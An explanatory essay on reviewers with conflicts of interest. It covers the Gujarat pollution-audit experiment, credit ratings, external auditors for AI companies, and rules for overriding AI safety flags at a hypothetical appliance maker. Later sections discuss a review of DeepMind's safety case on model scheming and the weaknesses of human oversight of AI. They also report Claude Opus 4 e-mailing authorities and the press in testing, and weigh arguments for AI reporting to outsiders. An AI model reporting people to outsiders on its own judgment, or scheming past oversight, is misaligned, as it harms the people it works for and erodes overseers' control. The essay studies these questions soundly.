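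Late in the second year, the colleges also took measurements at factories on the old system, without warning the auditors. The colleges found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limit. The auditors had reported about 85 per cent, so they had falsely passed about 29 per cent of all readings. For particulates (fine dust and droplets in the air), the auditors put 73 per cent of readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where the colleges found only 19 per cent. If the factories had been skilfully keeping their pollution just under the limit, the colleges would have found this too, so the auditors must have invented many of their readings.

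The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but its auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent for the colleges.

Factories on the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison group. Nearly all of the improvement was in waste water, and the researchers found no clear change in air pollution. The size of the effect depends on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

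The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions and many of them remained above the limit. The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed factories' behaviour mainly where punishment was likely. An independent reviewer at the appliance maker would likewise achieve little by upholding flags if the company kept selling the kettles.

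A companion report by the same team, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives early results from a simpler reform that roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. Inspected factories received more citations but did not significantly reduce their pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, not far from the audit result, so this is only weak evidence that better audits work where extra inspections don't.

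### The same auditors under two sets of rules

Auditors volunteered for the new system. If honest auditors were more likely to volunteer, reports under the new system would have been more accurate even if its rules had no effect. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second).

These firms' readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories on the new system than at those on the old one. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so there is no sign that the result came from attracting better firms. Higher pay also didn't simply give firms the means to do careful work, since a firm could have spent the extra money on its other audits too. The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare each auditor's reading with the college's reading at the same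 factory. That estimate for the same firms still favours the new system, but chance could explain it (*p* = 0.12), partly because it uses less than a tenth as many readings.

This result suggests that a company suspicious of its reviewers may not need to find more honest people, because the ones it has may judge differently once somebody else selects and pays them. It also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to Bazerman, Loewenstein and others, that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But an auditor who spends three days a year at a textile plant is not very deeply involved, so a product manager who has spent two years working on a kettle might not become impartial just because head office changes the bonus.

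Murrie and colleagues also assigned forensic experts at random and paid them a flat fee to score offenders, but the experts' scores still leaned towards the side they believed had hired them. Random assignment and a flat fee may therefore not be enough if reviewers think of one party as their client. In Gujarat, the factory was no longer the client, and somebody else checked the readings.

### Why the parts of the reform are hard to separate

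Every factory on the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The researchers say that they had too few factories to test the parts one by one. They also argue that some parts would fail alone:

- If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can pocket a higher fee and go on inventing them.
- If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work, even with checks.
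- If the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, an auditor chosen by lottery will still cut corners.

There are some clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution at factories on the new system had been falling during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, although the researchers did not assign it at random and something else may have changed that season. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at factories on the old system, perhaps because they realised that the colleges might check there too. Duflo and colleagues also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

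The appliance maker could adopt all of these measures. Head office would pay reviewers a flat fee per flag and assign the flags by lottery, and only the board could dismiss a reviewer. Each verdict would go to the safety engineers and the product manager at the same time. A second person would then do a blind re-review of a random fifth of the year's 200 flags, or 40 flags. If a reviewer wrongly cleared ten flags, there would be an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the second person re-reviewed at least one of them. If the company checked only one flag in 20, the chance would fall to 40 per cent. Both figures assume that the reviewer cannot tell which flags the company will check.

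If the company adopted only the central fee and let managers keep choosing their reviewers, it could not expect the same results as in Gujarat. Even the full reform has only a two-year record, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the second measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Credit ratings that issuers pay for

Financial markets have a similar problem on a much larger scale. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and a better rating lets it borrow more cheaply. The agency has a stake in pleasing the company, which may otherwise hire another agency.

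Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of whether this affects ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different rating methods could explain a constant gap, but they less easily explain one that grows with the value of the client.

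Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. This is encouraging for a company that cannot afford outside reviewers, because it suggests that employees of the same company can judge differently if they work less closely with the client. But the two teams had different jobs, and the surveillance team may have had better information as well as a smaller stake.

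Reforms have mostly left the basic arrangement in place. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front. This makes it harder for an issuer to pay only for a good rating, but it can still take its next bond to a more generous agency. Later American law restricted the other services that agencies may sell to the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues wrote in their 2013 study that they knew of no reform in any market that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

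### Changing auditors every few years

Another remedy is mandatory rotation, which forces a company to replace its auditor after a fixed period. An auditor who must leave soon has less future income to protect and less time to grow close to the client. Three former chairmen of America's Securities and Exchange Commission supported rotation when Congress was reforming company audits in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

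Gujarat's experience gives little support to the idea that rotating auditors is enough on its own. Under the old system, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, yet auditors still falsely passed 29 per cent of readings. There was no comparison group without this limit, so nobody can say whether the figure would have been higher without it. The limit was not enough because the factory also chose the next auditor, so a firm about to lose one client still needed a reputation for leniency to win another.

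Rotation also wastes some of what reviewers have learned. Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments longer than one year may be better in complex settings. A reviewer of kettle reports might need months to learn which faults are harmless, and would raise more false alarms in the meantime. If the company assigned reviewers by lottery for, say, three years, it would keep more of that knowledge without letting managers pick the replacement.

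### The auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety. They will also aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

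Each company will therefore choose its own auditor and presumably pay the fee. This resembles the old system in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it does not define who may do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the largest risks. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do it, but the criticism is easy to check against the list of commitments.

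It could help if the board committee, rather than the managers trying to release a model, chose the auditor and received the report first. But the committee's members would still have a duty to the company, and an auditor who wanted to keep the contract would know that.

Under the Gujarat model, the companies would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign auditors by lottery, and a second firm would repeat some of the tests. The lottery would protect auditors' independence less with six clients than with hundreds of factories, because an auditor who offended one company would risk losing a sixth of this market if the companies ever regained the right to choose. Few firms may be able to do the work, and each would need time to learn a developer's systems.

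The outside body might be a government agency, but governments have stakes too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is an independent division of the US Commerce Department that works on AI safety, and the request raised concerns about its independence. An administration that wants American companies to lead in AI could pressure an auditor much as a company with a launch date could.

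### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In May 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's February report on the risks of its own models (METR, 2026). The section covered the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. METR also published a second version that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and promised a further update if the actual changes affected its opinion. In that version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

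According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR had said that the February argument missed this kind of acceleration, but that does not show that METR's criticism led Anthropic to acknowledge it.

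METR evidently felt free to disagree in public. But it also assessed changes that Anthropic had not yet published, which presumably required the company's cooperation. Even if METR takes no money from Anthropic, it depends on the company for that kind of access, which Anthropic could withdraw without dismissing anyone.

### An uninvited review of Google DeepMind

Reviewers who rely on published material avoid that dependence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind published about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued in this one that the model was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not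 intend.

The reviewers chose the safety case themselves, as an example to try out their method on. Google DeepMind did not select them, but it clarified the safety case's main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers thank a non-profit programme, the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, for managing the project, and name no funder.

The safety case relied on the idea that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding their actions. A scheming model under similar oversight would therefore need the same skill, which tests suggested Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked. Barrett and colleagues replied that people have caused enormous damage under ordinary oversight without hiding anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost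 the United Kingdom alone an estimated 2 billion dollars or more. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over 460 million dollars.

The reviewers also questioned whether people can oversee AI systems as they oversee colleagues. An AI system works faster and may produce more than anyone can read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. People overseeing it may trust it too readily, stop noticing its alerts, run out of time or fall for misleading output. The safety case did not describe the oversight in practical terms. The reviewers were partly developing doubts that Google DeepMind had already published about related weaknesses.

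The reviewers' independence limited what they knew. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the model's release or had written it only as research. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within the AI laboratory or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They had to supply their own definition of severe harm. The review took six people about four person-months in total.

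### The case against outsiders

The main objection to outside reviewers is that they know less. The company can reduce this problem by letting the manager submit facts, such as a prototype batch number, while the retired engineer makes the decision. But some of what the manager knows, such as which repair shops exaggerate, is hard to put in a form the engineer can check.

Outsiders also cost more. In Gujarat, the new audit fee was nearly twice what factories had been paying, and the second measurements added to the cost. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of the reform at about 1,300 dollars per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at 7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. The appliance maker can make its own estimate from the earlier example of randomly assigned flags, where the managers' extra clearances caused a net loss of 1,140 per 100 flags. A reviewer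 without a stake is therefore worth up to 11.4 more per flag, on a scale where a false alarm is a loss of 5. But most of that benefit goes to customers who avoid a fire, so the company may not be willing to pay for such a reviewer unless a law or the threat of lawsuits forces it to.

Outside reviewers also have stakes of their own. An auditor who hopes for more work from the company has a reason to be lenient, and one who wants to be known for finding problems has a reason to find them. Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach they recommend to counter the confirmation bias of the people who wrote the safety case. This is sensible, but it makes a long list of faults less surprising. One of their two main examples, Knight Capital, also falls short of their own definition of severe harm. They require losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths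 or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half that sum. The CrowdStrike failure does meet the definition, so their objection still holds.

The threshold model shows how far an outsider might err towards caution. Suppose the retired engineer bears a fifth of the harm from a fire, through blame and a damaged reputation, but only 1 per cent of the cost of a delay. The engineer then loses 0.05 from a false alarm and 20 from a miss, so the engineer's threshold for upholding a flag is 0.05/20.05, or about 0.25 per cent, compared with the correct threshold of 4.8 per cent. The engineer would delay sales of a kettle with a one-in-100 chance of being dangerous, at an expected cost of 4.95 to prevent an expected loss of 1.

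A strict reviewer can also make companies more secretive. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that public criticism of a safety case may discourage developers from sharing the next one, and say they tried to keep their criticism constructive for that reason. Such secrecy would hinder uninvited reviewers, who can examine only what a company publishes.

An auditor can have a reputation for accuracy rather than for severity or leniency. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even under Gujarat's old system. A company can strengthen the incentive to be accurate by cutting the engineer's bonus both for stopping a safe kettle and for passing a dangerous one.

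## Rules that restrict, delay or escalate an override

Replacing the product manager with an outsider removes the stake but loses some of the manager's knowledge. The company can instead keep the manager as reviewer and limit which flags the manager may clear, how quickly and with whose agreement. Economists call choosing such limits the delegation problem. A principal (the company) lets a better-informed agent (the manager) decide, knowing that the agent wants something different. In the basic version, the principal can't use payments to change what the agent wants and can only choose which decisions to allow.

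### How much freedom to give a biased expert

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) traces the literature on delegation to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work. One of the main results in that literature concerns when a principal should let an agent choose freely within a fixed range. Economists have used that result to explain spending caps for managers and price ceilings for monopolies.

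Suppose the AI system scores reports for danger from 0 to 100, and its scores are too high by anywhere from 0 to 40 points. Every value in that range is equally likely, and only the manager knows the right correction. Because of the launch, the manager always wants to subtract 10 points too many. The company measures its loss by squaring each error, so large errors count for more.

| Rule | What happens | Average squared error |
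| --- | --- | --- |
| Full freedom | The manager takes off 10 points too many every time | 100 |
| No freedom | The company takes 20 points off every score | 133 |
| A cap of 30 points | The manager takes off 10 too many if the right correction is under 20, and exactly 30 otherwise | 67 |

The cap beats both extremes because it binds only on the largest corrections, where the errors run in both directions and average zero. Its drawback is that when the right correction is 40, the company and the manager would both prefer to take off more than 30. But if the company allowed that, the manager would do it too often. The best cap gets tighter as the bias grows, and once the manager wants to take off 20 points too many, the company does best to allow no freedom. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) likewise finds that a permitted range is the best rule when the two sides' preferences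 are sufficiently aligned.

Kleiner also shows that giving even a very biased agent some freedom can be worthwhile if several decisions are linked. The company could require the manager to take a total of exactly 40 points off two reports, divided however the manager chooses. A manager who is equally biased on both has no reason to favour either, so the split shows which kettle is safer. The average squared error is then 67 per report, however large the bias. But this fails if only one product is about to launch. It is also a poor rule for severe flags, because the manager must take off the 40 points even if both kettles are dangerous.

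All these averages assume that the company knows how often each correction is right. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and judges each rule by its worst case. By that standard, no fixed limit does better than both full freedom and no freedom. In the example, the worst squared error is 100 with or without the cap. Varying the limits at random lowers it only to about 95 at this level of bias. The best random rule always allows a cautious default and always forbids small departures from it. It sometimes allows larger departures, and the agent chooses one only when the facts call for a big change. A company can copy part of this by requiring a full case for every clearance of a severe flag, so that a manager cannot lower a score by a few points whenever it is convenient.

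A cap is useless against a manager who would clear every flag regardless of the evidence, because that manager always makes the largest correction allowed. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) finds that a principal (here, the company) learns nothing from such an agent (the manager) by setting a permitted range, and should instead accept or reject the agent's proposals. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A company should therefore use vetoes sparingly, where the manager's stake is very large.

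### Why the system should not exaggerate its warnings

If managers clear too many flags, the AI system's designers may be tempted to exaggerate its warnings. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication between an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the message but has different preferences. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and under further assumptions the messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

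In the earlier threshold example, the company wants the manager to uphold any flag with more than a 4.8 per cent chance of being right, but the manager upholds only those above 32 per cent. Suppose the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent. If the system reports them accurately, the manager upholds the flags above 32 per cent. Now suppose the designers label every flag above 4.8 per cent "serious danger". Once the manager works this out, the label indicates only an average chance of about 27 per cent, so the manager clears every flag that carries it, including those above 32 per cent that would have been upheld under accurate reporting.

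A milder version can work. If the system printed the label only on cases above 15 per cent, the average would be 32.5 per cent and the manager would uphold them all, including many that the manager would have cleared after seeing an honest figure. But this works only if the manager cannot tell the strong cases from the weak ones, and it hides useful information from honest reviewers too. The designers would also be constantly tempted to lower the cut-off. *Skewed Information Transmission* (Dilmé, 2018) shows that communication can become much less precise even when the two sides differ only in how much they mind errors in each direction, provided the sender's information is slightly noisy. Designers who fear misses and managers who fear false alarms are in roughly that position.

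### Dividing authority between people and AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) examines whether a person or an AI system should make the final decision. In the model, the AI system finds the company's best option with some probability, and the person can also find good options by making an effort. The person works harder when they have the final say, and may "fall asleep at the wheel" when the system has it.

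Suppose the system finds the best option 60 per cent of the time. Under one simple set of assumptions about effort, the person finds their preferred option 70 per cent of the time when in charge and 40 per cent when the system is. If that option is worth 80 per cent as much to the company as the best one, the company gets 0.74 of the maximum with the person in charge and 0.73 with the system in charge. If a bigger stake reduces the 80 per cent to 65, the figures become 0.64 and 0.70, so the system should decide. The model also implies that a company may prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. However, in the model the company has a harmless fallback when nobody finds a good option, which a manager choosing between a fire and a missed launch does not have.

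*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when an AI system should act alone and when it should ask. At each step, the system chooses to act alone ("play") or "ask", while a human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action only if the system asks and the human oversees. In their first theorem, Overman and Bayati prove that if the system gains by switching from asking to playing, the switch cannot make the human worse off. They assume that a single shared function captures how each side's gains change when it changes its own behaviour, and that the human does not benefit merely from being asked more often.

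The stronger results hold only if the human and the system share the same reward, which penalises unsafe actions and the effort of asking and overseeing. If any safe way of working together exists, one such way uses the least oversight, and neither side can reduce that oversight further on its own without giving up safety. In a test based on office and household tasks, two language models trained on such a reward learned to ask and oversee at over 99 per cent of risky steps and under 4 per cent of safe ones. A language model played the human, so the test provides little evidence about how people behave.

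The manager with a launch date does not meet these conditions. A person who gains by clearing flags may well like being asked. The theorem also protects the human in the game, here the manager, whose interests include the bonus, but it does not protect the customer. Overman and Bayati give a bound for rewards that differ slightly. If each side has private rewards of up to 3 per step and a reward one step later counts for 99 per cent as much, the human can lose at most 1,200. A miss counts as a loss of 100 in the running example, so the bound offers little assurance.

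### Five rules for the appliance maker

The company needs rules that work when interests differ. These are the main ones, from mildest to strictest.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | What happens meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written reason | Any clearance | The manager | The clearance takes effect |
| Second signature | A clearance by someone with a stake | The manager and a reviewer without one | The flag stands |
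| Hold | An attempt to clear a severe flag | The second reviewer, then the head of safety | The product does not ship |
| Automatic referral | Eight clearances in a reviewer's last 20 flags | A blind re-reviewer | Earlier clearances stand unless the re-reviewer objects |
| Notice to a regulator | The company clears a severe flag over the second reviewer's objection | The company, unless the regulator steps in | The regulator has both opinions |

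Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that reviewers justify an override in their own words. This takes little effort and makes later checks possible. But a manager can have a chatbot write a plausible justification in seconds, so the company should insist on a fact that somebody can verify. Kasneci and Kasneci would reserve independent verification for high-risk actions, where requiring a second signature also makes sense.

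A second signature helps more when the second reviewer judges independently. In the earlier example of 60 real hazards and 40 false alarms, the manager cleared 24 of the hazards and a neutral reviewer cleared 6. If their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both signatures will reduce the number of hazards cleared to 2.4 on average, but about six false alarms will be upheld instead of the manager's two. At the usual costs, the loss falls from 2,410 to about 270. If the second reviewer reads the manager's argument first and accepts half of the wrong clearances, the loss is about 1,230. Managers can also defeat the rule by choosing an agreeable colleague or approving each other's overrides. The company should pick the second reviewer at random and ask for a judgment before showing them the manager's.

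A hold needs a rule for what happens if the second reviewer hasn't acted by the deadline. If the flag lapses after three days, the manager can get past it by keeping the second reviewer busy until then. If the hold lasts until somebody acts, a reviewer can block a product by ignoring the case. Passing the case to a more senior person at the deadline avoids both problems, provided that person doesn't run sales. The manager's most likely way around a hold is to get the flag classed as less severe, so changing the severity should also count as an override.

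The referral rule applies once a reviewer has cleared eight of 20 flags. In the randomised example, managers cleared 42 per cent of their flags and neutral reviewers cleared 18 per cent. At those rates, a manager has about a 65 per cent chance of reaching the limit, and a neutral reviewer has about a 2 per cent chance. A manager who knows the limit can stop at seven and use those clearances on the flags that most threaten the launch. Weighting clearances by severity would help prevent this.

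The requirement to notify a regulator is the hardest rule to enforce, because the company can avoid it by persuading the second reviewer to withdraw the objection. The log should therefore keep that reviewer's original opinion. Notification also adds little if the regulator receives hundreds of notices and reads none of them.

### One severe flag from start to finish

Twelve days before the launch of a new kettle, a shop with early stock reports that the base of one has caught fire. The AI system marks the report as a severe hazard. The manager tries to clear the warning, and writes that the kettle came from prototype batch 7, which had a faulty thermostat that engineers have since replaced.

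Because the flag is severe and the manager has a stake, the clearance has no effect yet and the launch stock stays in the warehouse. A lottery picks a safety engineer from another division. The engineer reads the original report without the manager's note and puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent. Someone then checks the manager's claim. The serial number belongs to batch 9, which is the launch stock, so the engineer refuses to sign. At that probability, clearing the flag has an expected loss of 30 and upholding it has an expected loss of 3.5.

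The manager appeals to the head of safety, who has two working days to answer before the case goes to a committee of the board. This was the manager's eighth clearance in 20 flags, so the previous seven go to blind re-review. The head of safety upholds the flag, and engineers take some of the launch kettles apart and find the fault. In the United States, the company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of having good reason to think the product has a dangerous defect. If the head of safety had cleared the flag over the engineer's objection, the company's own rule would have required it to send the regulator both opinions.

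If the kettle really had come from batch 7, the engineer might have lowered the estimate to 1 per cent and signed, and the stock would have left a day late.

### Dissent at the American nuclear regulator

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have long had formal ways to challenge safety decisions. They can use the non-concurrence process to object to drafts that staff are still reviewing, and the differing professional opinion process to object to positions the agency has already adopted.

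NRC (2023) describes the second process. An employee or contractor normally raises the disagreement with managers first, then files a form that explains why the issue matters for safety and what could happen if the agency ignores it. The employee may suggest members for the review panel, which consists of agency experts who are independent of the issue. The panel makes recommendations, and a senior manager decides. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal the decision to the agency's top official or, in some cases, to the commissioners.

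Filing does not suspend the disputed decision. Senior officials should act on a filing that appears urgent for public safety, but otherwise employees must carry out the tasks that follow from the final decision even if they still disagree. The directive forbids reprisals and lets an employee file through a manager who keeps their name confidential. The target times were 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, about ten months in total, which is far too slow for a possible emergency.

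The NRC has repeatedly revised the process after criticism. Its 2004 revision followed an Inspector General's audit in 2000 and a special review panel in 2002. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which supports nuclear power, held a workshop on the agency's culture in June 2025 for former commissioners, managers and staff. One of the workshop's four sessions dealt partly with improving both processes.

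The latest changes to the NRC's Differing Views Program came in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), staff use the two processes about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. The new target for a differing professional opinion is 11 to 21 business days. Officials will rank each case by safety significance, and the staff assigned to it will work on nothing else. Two trials of the non-concurrence process averaged 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past.

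Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that reviews would stay as thorough as before. Two quick trials cannot establish that, and Congress and the president have ordered the agency to work faster. The low number of cases is also hard to interpret, because informal discussion may settle most disputes or people may be afraid to file. The process does at least leave a record for senior officials.

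The appliance maker could copy the independent panel and the appeal. But an employee needs courage to file an objection, whereas an AI system raises flags automatically. The company therefore has too many objections to examine, so severity rankings would matter even more.

### Boeing engineers who act for the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to check on its behalf that aircraft meet safety rules. Like a safety engineer at the appliance maker, they work for a company that wants to deliver its products on time. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House of Representatives committee later made public, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

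After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. It forbids supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft from interfering with employees who do safety work for the FAA, and provides for civil penalties. Interference includes threats, harassment, and giving these employees other duties that conflict with their safety work. The rule on conflicting duties matters here because it covers a stake that arises from someone's job, even if nobody has threatened them.

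An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for a series of violations. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had found that the aircraft did not comply.

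That case suggests that the legal ban did not end the pressure, though a member did refuse and the regulator found out. No published comparison shows how many approvals the law changed. The panel's finding about pay is the most useful one for the appliance maker, because a second signature is little protection if the manager who wants it can influence the signer's salary.

### The cost of making only clearances difficult

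All five rules make it harder to clear a flag, but none makes it harder to raise or uphold one. The European guidelines on overriding banks' credit ratings are similarly one-sided. This asymmetry is reasonable if misses are much worse than false alarms and the reviewer gains by clearing flags. It also makes it harder for reviewers to correct an oversensitive system.

The threshold model shows how the same rule affects different people. Suppose the paperwork and waiting cost a reviewer *k* for each clearance. The reviewer then upholds a flag if

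*p* > (*c* + *b* − *k*) / (*c* + *sL*).

For the manager in the earlier example, a burden of 6.8 lowers the threshold from 32 per cent to the correct 4.8. But the same burden lowers the threshold of a reviewer with no stake below zero, so they uphold every flag, however trivial. The company should therefore apply the rules to people with a stake and to severe flags, and let neutral reviewers clear ordinary flags easily.

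Delay is the most visible drawback. Suppose a two-day hold counts as a loss of 0.5, releasing a hazardous product counts as a loss of 100, and the second reviewer catches nine out of ten real hazards. Ignoring safe products that the reviewer wrongly blocks, the hold is worthwhile if at least one in 180 flags is a real hazard. Severe flags easily meet that threshold, but a system that flagged every report probably wouldn't. Delay can also endanger customers if the new kettle is safer than the one it replaces, because they keep buying the older model in the meantime.

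Second reviewers can tire too. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as the number of requests grew. A safety engineer who receives five clearances a month can examine each one, but one who receives 50 a day will probably start signing them without reading them. Requiring a third signature might make this worse, because each person can assume the others have checked.

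If clearing a flag takes more work than upholding it, reviewers uphold more false alarms, which makes the system's record look better than it is. The company can counter this by having neutral reviewers check a random sample of upheld flags, and by requiring the designers to justify any category of flag that proves correct less than 4.8 per cent of the time.

### Whether an AI system may report a cleared warning

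A company can program its software to send the safety department every severe warning that a reviewer clears. This is ordinary record-keeping, because the company has chosen both the trigger and the recipient. It is much more controversial for an AI system to decide for itself that a manager has hidden a danger and to tell a regulator or a journalist.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes e-mailed the authorities and the press about apparent wrongdoing when testers gave it access to e-mail and told it to act boldly. Many users objected that they could not trust a tool that might inform on them. Anthropic said it had seen the behavior only in testing, with unusual instructions and access.

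Anthropic and OpenAI have since published policies against models reporting to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to basically rule out such reporting, at least for now. Anthropic accepts that it could be right in principle once other options have run out, but thinks that the model's judgment isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do great harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to take on goals of their own, and gives whistleblowing as an example. Both policies allow a model to raise concerns with the people it works for, or to decline to help.

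Caution is sensible when AI systems can report suspected wrongdoing. A system that reviews a million documents a day and wrongly suspects a crime in one out of 10,000 will make 100 false accusations daily. Somebody could also plant false evidence to provoke a report about a rival. And an AI system has access to only some files, so it may report a faulty kettle that an engineer has already fixed.

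The objection to a complete ban on AI systems reporting outside the company is that every internal channel may lead to someone with a stake in overruling the warnings. At U.S. Bank, officials removed warnings from a presentation to the chief executive and hid the alert caps from the regulator. An AI system that could report only to those officials would have achieved nothing. A human employee can go outside the company, often with legal protection.

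Authorised reporting is a reasonable compromise. A law or contract could require the software to notify a named regulator whenever a company clears a severe flag over a neutral reviewer's objection. The model would not have to judge anyone's motives, and the company would know the rule in advance. The rule would miss wrongdoing that nobody foresaw, and outsiders would have to check that the company had not altered the trigger. An automatic rule would also still need a threshold for reporting, and much of the argument after the Tumbler Ridge shooting was about where OpenAI's staff had set the threshold for calling the police.

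### Keeping the final word with people

Many researchers and lawmakers hold that a person must always be able to overrule an AI system, and EU law requires this for high-risk systems. People can answer for a decision in court, and they can correct a system whose designers misunderstood the problem. A fault in one model can affect every product it screens at once, so if nobody could overrule it, a single bad update might stop all of a company's sales.

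Athey and colleagues' model gives the system the final say when the person's interests are far enough from the company's, but the principal in that model chooses between one person and one machine. The appliance maker can also choose a different person. Dessein identifies cases in which a principal does best to hand the decision to an intermediary instead of the informed agent, and a safety engineer who hears the manager's evidence before deciding is such an intermediary. Under the five rules, the AI system can delay a shipment and determine who hears the case. A person can always release the kettle, but the manager cannot do so alone.
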